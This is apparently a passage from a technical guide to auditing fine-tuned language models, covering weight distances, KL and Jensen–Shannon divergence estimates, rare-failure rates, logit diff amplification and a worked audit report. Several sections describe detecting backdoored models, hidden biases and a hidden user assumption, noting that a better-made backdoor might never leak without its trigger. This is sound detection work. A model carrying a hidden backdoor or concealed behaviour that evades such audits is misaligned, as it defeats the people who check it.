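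Weights can also reveal the parents of a merged model. If a developer averages models A and B in proportions $a$ and $1 - a$, each weight in the merged model is $a\,\theta_A + (1-a)\,\theta_B$, where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the corresponding weights in A and B. If a weight is 0.2 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.3 in the merged model, then $a = 0.75$. Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in every model and find the proportions that best fit all the samples. Their tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes per model, whereas a full 7-billion-weight model is about 15 gigabytes.

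#### Why relatives need not behave alike

Shared ancestry leaves traces in most of a model's weights, while a change in behaviour may depend on very few of them. Setting the super weight in a copy of Llama-7B to zero ruins the model, but any of these tests should still identify the copy as a relative.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also compared the models' next-token predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on computer code, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than the first Llama differed from Amber, a model trained independently of it. Someone who judged ancestry by the similarity of predictions would therefore have picked the wrong pair as related, and someone who assumed that related models predict more alike would also have been wrong about these pairs.

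Conversely, a network trained from new random weights to reproduce another model's outputs can behave almost identically to that model. The two are still independent by the definition that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use, and a test on their weights should find no relation.

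## How to measure a functional change, and what can go wrong

We estimate functional distance by averaging the two models' output differences $d_i$ over $N$ inputs:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, and SE is the standard error. For about 95% of samples, the true average lies within two standard errors of the estimate. If 400 prompts give an average KL divergence of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error is 0.006 and the 95% interval runs from 0.038 to 0.062. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts.

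The formula assumes independent measurements, but tokens in the same answer are not independent. We should therefore average over the tokens of each prompt first and let $N$ be the number of prompts. Treating 400 answers of 200 tokens each as 80,000 independent measurements can understate the error by a factor of up to 14.

Benjamin and colleagues needed only a few hundred images because their networks' outputs changed by fairly similar amounts across inputs. Between successive training updates, the standard deviation across images grew in proportion to the distance, so a fixed number of images gave a similar percentage error throughout training. For the distance from the starting weights, the standard deviation was larger relative to the average early in training, so the same precision took more images then.

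### Why a few hundred prompts miss rare behaviour

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's answer to 1 prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 500 prompts has a 95% chance ($0.9999^{500}$) of including none of the affected ones. For a 95% chance of including at least one, we need about 30,000 prompts. Even then, the change would be hard to detect from the average KL divergence, since a divergence of 5 on the affected prompts adds only 0.0005 to the average over all prompts.

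If a model fails on none of $N$ random prompts, its failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, or 0.6% for 500 prompts. Extrapolating from the worst scores in a test set can help estimate the failure rate. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that one such method typically overestimates the rate, which is the safer error, but that this bias is offset if the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

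A failure can also be rare among the answers to a single prompt. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. When they drew 2,000 samples each from the original and fine-tuned models, they typically found no insecure answers. That limits both failure rates to about 0.15% but doesn't show whether fine-tuning lowered the rate. Establishing that by direct sampling took roughly 350,000 samples.

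### Which inputs, and whose answers

The inputs should match the question. A developer who wants to know what customers will notice needs a sample of customers' prompts, and one who suspects a change in medical advice needs medical prompts. Reporting each set separately is better than mixing them. If the average KL divergence is 0.4 on medical prompts and 0.01 on all others, a mixture with 10% medical prompts gives an average of 0.049, which is far from the average for either group.

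For language models, we also have to choose the text on which we compare the two models' predictions, which can be a fixed text or an answer generated by one of the models. This choice is linked to the direction of the KL divergence, because $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ averages over what $P$ would produce. The measure is most sensitive to things the model has started to do if $P$ is the fine-tuned model, and to things it has stopped doing if $P$ is the original.

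Suppose the original model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.001, the fine-tuned model gives it 0.1, and both models put the remaining probability on one harmless token. The KL divergence is 0.37 with the fine-tuned model as $P$ and 0.10 with the original as $P$. An auditor looking for new harmful behaviour should at least report the first figure.

Very small divergences are also prone to numerical error, which *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) analyses. If $P$ is (0.5, 0.5) and $Q$ is (0.501, 0.499), the two terms of the sum are about −0.000999 and +0.001001. They add up to 0.000002, so a 0.1% rounding error in either term is half as large as the result. Adding $Q(v) - P(v)$ to each term makes every term non-negative, so the terms no longer cancel. The total stays the same because these additions sum to zero. This adjustment can't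 recover a difference that rounding has already removed from the models' outputs. A simple check is to compare two separate runs of the original model, since any divergence between them comes from the computation.

### Single tokens or whole answers

A KL divergence can compare the models' predictions for one token or for a whole answer. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but we can sample answers $y$ from $P$ and use the identity

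$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and the answer up to token $t$. The simplest estimator instead averages $\log P(y)/Q(y)$ over the sampled answers. It is correct on average, but an individual answer can give a negative value, although a KL divergence never is negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that computing the exact divergence at each token and adding up the results is also correct on average and never has a higher variance.

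They tested this on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one sampled answer per prompt, both estimators averaged 6.76. The standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for the sum of exact divergences, so the simple one needs about twice as many samples for the same precision. Another estimator, common in RL software, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, partly because of numerical instability.

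Divergence summed over a whole answer grows with the answer's length. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens and 20 over 2,000. A model can therefore seem to have changed more just because it writes longer answers, so a report should also give the divergence per token and the typical answer length.

### When the change sits in a few tokens

An average per token also doesn't show how the change is distributed. A divergence of 0.01 at every token has the same average as a divergence of 0.5 at 2% of tokens and zero at the rest. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured this distribution in *Sparse but Critical* (March 2026), a study of models trained by RL on problems with checkable answers.

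The researchers compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RL-trained versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, on the RL-trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, even when one model gives a token zero probability, as happens when a program discards unlikely tokens before sampling. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

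They then tested whether the few divergent positions matter. The original model generated the solutions, except that the RL-trained model generated the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. A reverse test swapped the two models' roles. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with 32 solutions per problem.

| Model that writes | Model that chooses at divergent positions | Tokens replaced per solution | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
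|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

On AIME 2025, replacing 1.5% of the tokens was enough to match SimpleRL. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of replacements, so no single token determined the outcome. Most of the tokens the RL-trained models preferred at divergent positions were already among the original model's top three.

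The experiment shows that small average differences can accompany a threefold or fivefold difference in accuracy. It does not show that 38 tokens contain what RL taught the model. The RL-trained model has to process the whole solution to determine where the two models disagree, and its choices depend on everything written so far.

A companion study from the same team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), found a more efficient way than KL divergence to pick the tokens to replace. The researchers computed the signed difference $\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)$ for the token $y_t$ that the original model had just chosen, and replaced the token if RL had made it much less likely. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way matched the RL-trained model's accuracy. Choosing positions by KL divergence took clearly more replacements to reach the same accuracy,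 and replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly. Part of the reason may be that KL divergence is high wherever the two models disagree, even if the original model happened to choose the token that RL favours.

### Outputs or internal activations

A network can change even when its behavioural score stays flat. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (June 2026), Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA on helpful answers, harmless answers or both. At regular intervals, they recorded the activations for 750 prompts and treated each prompt's activations as a point in space. They then connected points within a set distance of each other and tracked the clusters and loops that appeared as they increased that distance.

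This structure changed most early in training. The three models without earlier instruction training refused 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, which the researchers regard as noise. In the fourth, which already followed instructions, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%.

The first three models changed in what they computed as well as internally. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token predictions at successive points in training moved, but the refusal rate was too coarse to register the change. The internal structure changed fastest at the same time as the predictions or, in several cases, slightly earlier, so activations may give some advance notice. Measuring activations cannot replace measuring outputs, because an internal change may not affect later layers.

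### Exaggerating the difference between two models

The measures so far show how much two models differ, but an auditor may also want to know what the difference is. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a report from an interpretability company, describes a way to make rare differences common. At each token, the program computes the logits of both models and samples from

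$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

Suppose the logit of a harmful token is 12 below that of the only alternative before fine-tuning and 9 below it afterwards. The fine-tuned model then chooses the harmful token about 1 time in 8,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap shrinks to 6 and the rate rises to about 1 in 400. With $\alpha = 2$, the gap is 3 and the rate is about 1 in 21.

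The report gives three examples:

- A Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad, gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question in 1 of 10,000 samples. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30.
- An OLMo model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 samples after 5% of its RL training. The amplified version complied in 1 of 25, and the fully trained model later complied in 1 of 100 without amplification.
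- A model with a backdoor wrote its hidden phrase in 1 of 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts and in 1 of 50 after amplification. The auditors did not need the trigger, but a better-made backdoor might never leak the phrase without it.

The best $\alpha$ depends on how much the logits differ. The OLMo example used $\alpha = 20$, which would be too high for a larger difference. Too large an $\alpha$ makes the text incoherent, and *Diff Mining* points out that this can happen before a very unlikely token becomes likely enough to appear. Its method avoids the problem by ranking the logit differences on a fixed text, without sampling from the exaggerated model. On models with hidden biases, one pass of this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

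Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how often a behaviour occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues turn it into an estimate of the true rate. Since their fine-tuning suppressed the insecure answers, they pushed the logits in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures became common. Over part of that range, the logarithm of the failure rate $P$ is nearly a straight line, so they extend it back:

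$$\log P(\beta) \approx \log P(\alpha^*) + (\beta - \alpha^*)\,s .$$

On this scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the original is at 0, and the sampled model is at $\alpha^*$. The slope $s$, computed from the token probabilities, is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures rise with $\alpha$. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at $\alpha^* = 4.5$. If the slope there were 1.5, the estimated failure rate of the fine-tuned model would be about 3 in 100,000.

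Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method did worse on longer programs that could fail in several ways, where one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code and versions of a single model. Other methods sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) needed 30 times fewer.

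### Asking a language model to compare answers

If the auditor can only send prompts and read answers, another language model can look for patterns in the answers. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar ones. The language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives riskier advice". A language model judge tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts by recording how often each behaviour appeared and how often it appeared in the predicted model's answers.

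For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the method found that the model gave harmful advice and that its answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 17 of the new prompts (3.4%). It identified the right model on all 17, but with so few prompts, its true accuracy could be as low as 84%. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found an undocumented increase in tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

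The method missed the main change in a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. It reported shorter and worse answers, which were real side effects. The researchers found that few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, and that the model's answers never stated it. Prompts about clothes or family might have exposed it, but only someone who already suspected it would choose them. Judges also make mistakes, so it is worth running the same procedure on two sets of answers from one model to see how many false differences it reports.

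### Controls for a claim based on weight distance

Someone who argues from the size of a weight difference should first make sure that both files use the same number format and the same order of neurons. Five further controls catch most of the remaining errors:

- Give the relative weight change for every layer as well as for the whole model, because a large change in one layer can disappear in the total.
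- Add a second norm, preferably the spectral norm. If it is large relative to the Frobenius norm, the update is concentrated in a few directions.
- Compare the update's effect on the outputs with that of random noise of the same length in each layer.
- Fine-tune a second copy with another random seed. The difference between the two copies shows how much of the change is due to chance in training.
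- Measure a functional distance on stated inputs. Without it, the other four controls cannot show how much the behaviour changed.

Per-layer values show where the weights moved, which may not be where the model's processing changed. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in six groups of related models. For each layer, they measured the relative Frobenius change in its weights and the change in how similar its activations were to those of other layers. Across 12 comparisons, the median correlation between the two measures was −0.014.

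They also copied blocks of neighbouring layers from models trained to reason into ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Blocks chosen by the shift in activations raised accuracy on three maths tests by 3 to 5 points on average. Equally wide blocks chosen by the largest weight change did worse in all 18 comparisons. Choosing blocks by activation shift was sensitive to the problems used to locate the shift, and worked less well with harder ones.

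### A report from raw numbers to a justified sentence

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights to answer customers more briefly, and an auditor has both versions in the same format. The figures here are invented.

1. The L2 distance is 4.2 and the original weights have a length of 1,673, so the relative weight change is 0.25%. A careless reader would stop here and write that the model is practically unchanged.

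2. The change is 0.1% in 28 of the 32 layers and 0.66% in the other four. It would be a mistake to conclude that the new behaviour is located in those four layers, since nobody has tested what they do.

3. In one matrix of those layers, the update's spectral norm is 12% of the original's, whereas noise of the same length would give about 0.7%. The update is therefore concentrated in a few directions. This still isn't proof of a large effect, because customers' prompts might not activate those directions.

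4. The auditor runs both models on 600 customer prompts, along the fine-tuned model's answers and with that model as $P$. The average KL divergence per token is 0.040, with a standard deviation of 0.060 between prompts. The standard error is 0.0024 and the 95% interval runs from 0.035 to 0.045. Counting every token as an independent measurement would make the interval much too narrow.

5. Five draws of noise, matched to the update in each layer, give divergences between 0.0004 and 0.0007. The update's effect is at least 57 times as large, so its size alone cannot explain it. Without this comparison, a reader could not tell whether any change of 0.25% would have done the same.

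6. A second copy, trained with another seed, diverges from the original by 0.042 and from the first copy by only 0.006. The two copies' weights are 3.9 apart, almost as far as each is from the original. Judging by weight distance, a careless reader would expect the copies to behave very differently from each other.

7. The average answer has shrunk from 310 tokens to 190. None of the 600 answers is harmful. To write that fine-tuning introduced no harmful behaviour would be wrong, because a rate of up to 0.5% is compatible with this result, and the auditor tested only customer prompts.

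The auditor can then write: "On 600 customer prompts, fine-tuning shortened the average answer from 310 to 190 tokens. It changed the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.040 per token (95% interval 0.035 to 0.045, with the fine-tuned model as $P$), at least 57 times the effect of random noise of the same size. A second training run gave a similar result. We saw no harmful answers, which puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on their rate on such prompts."
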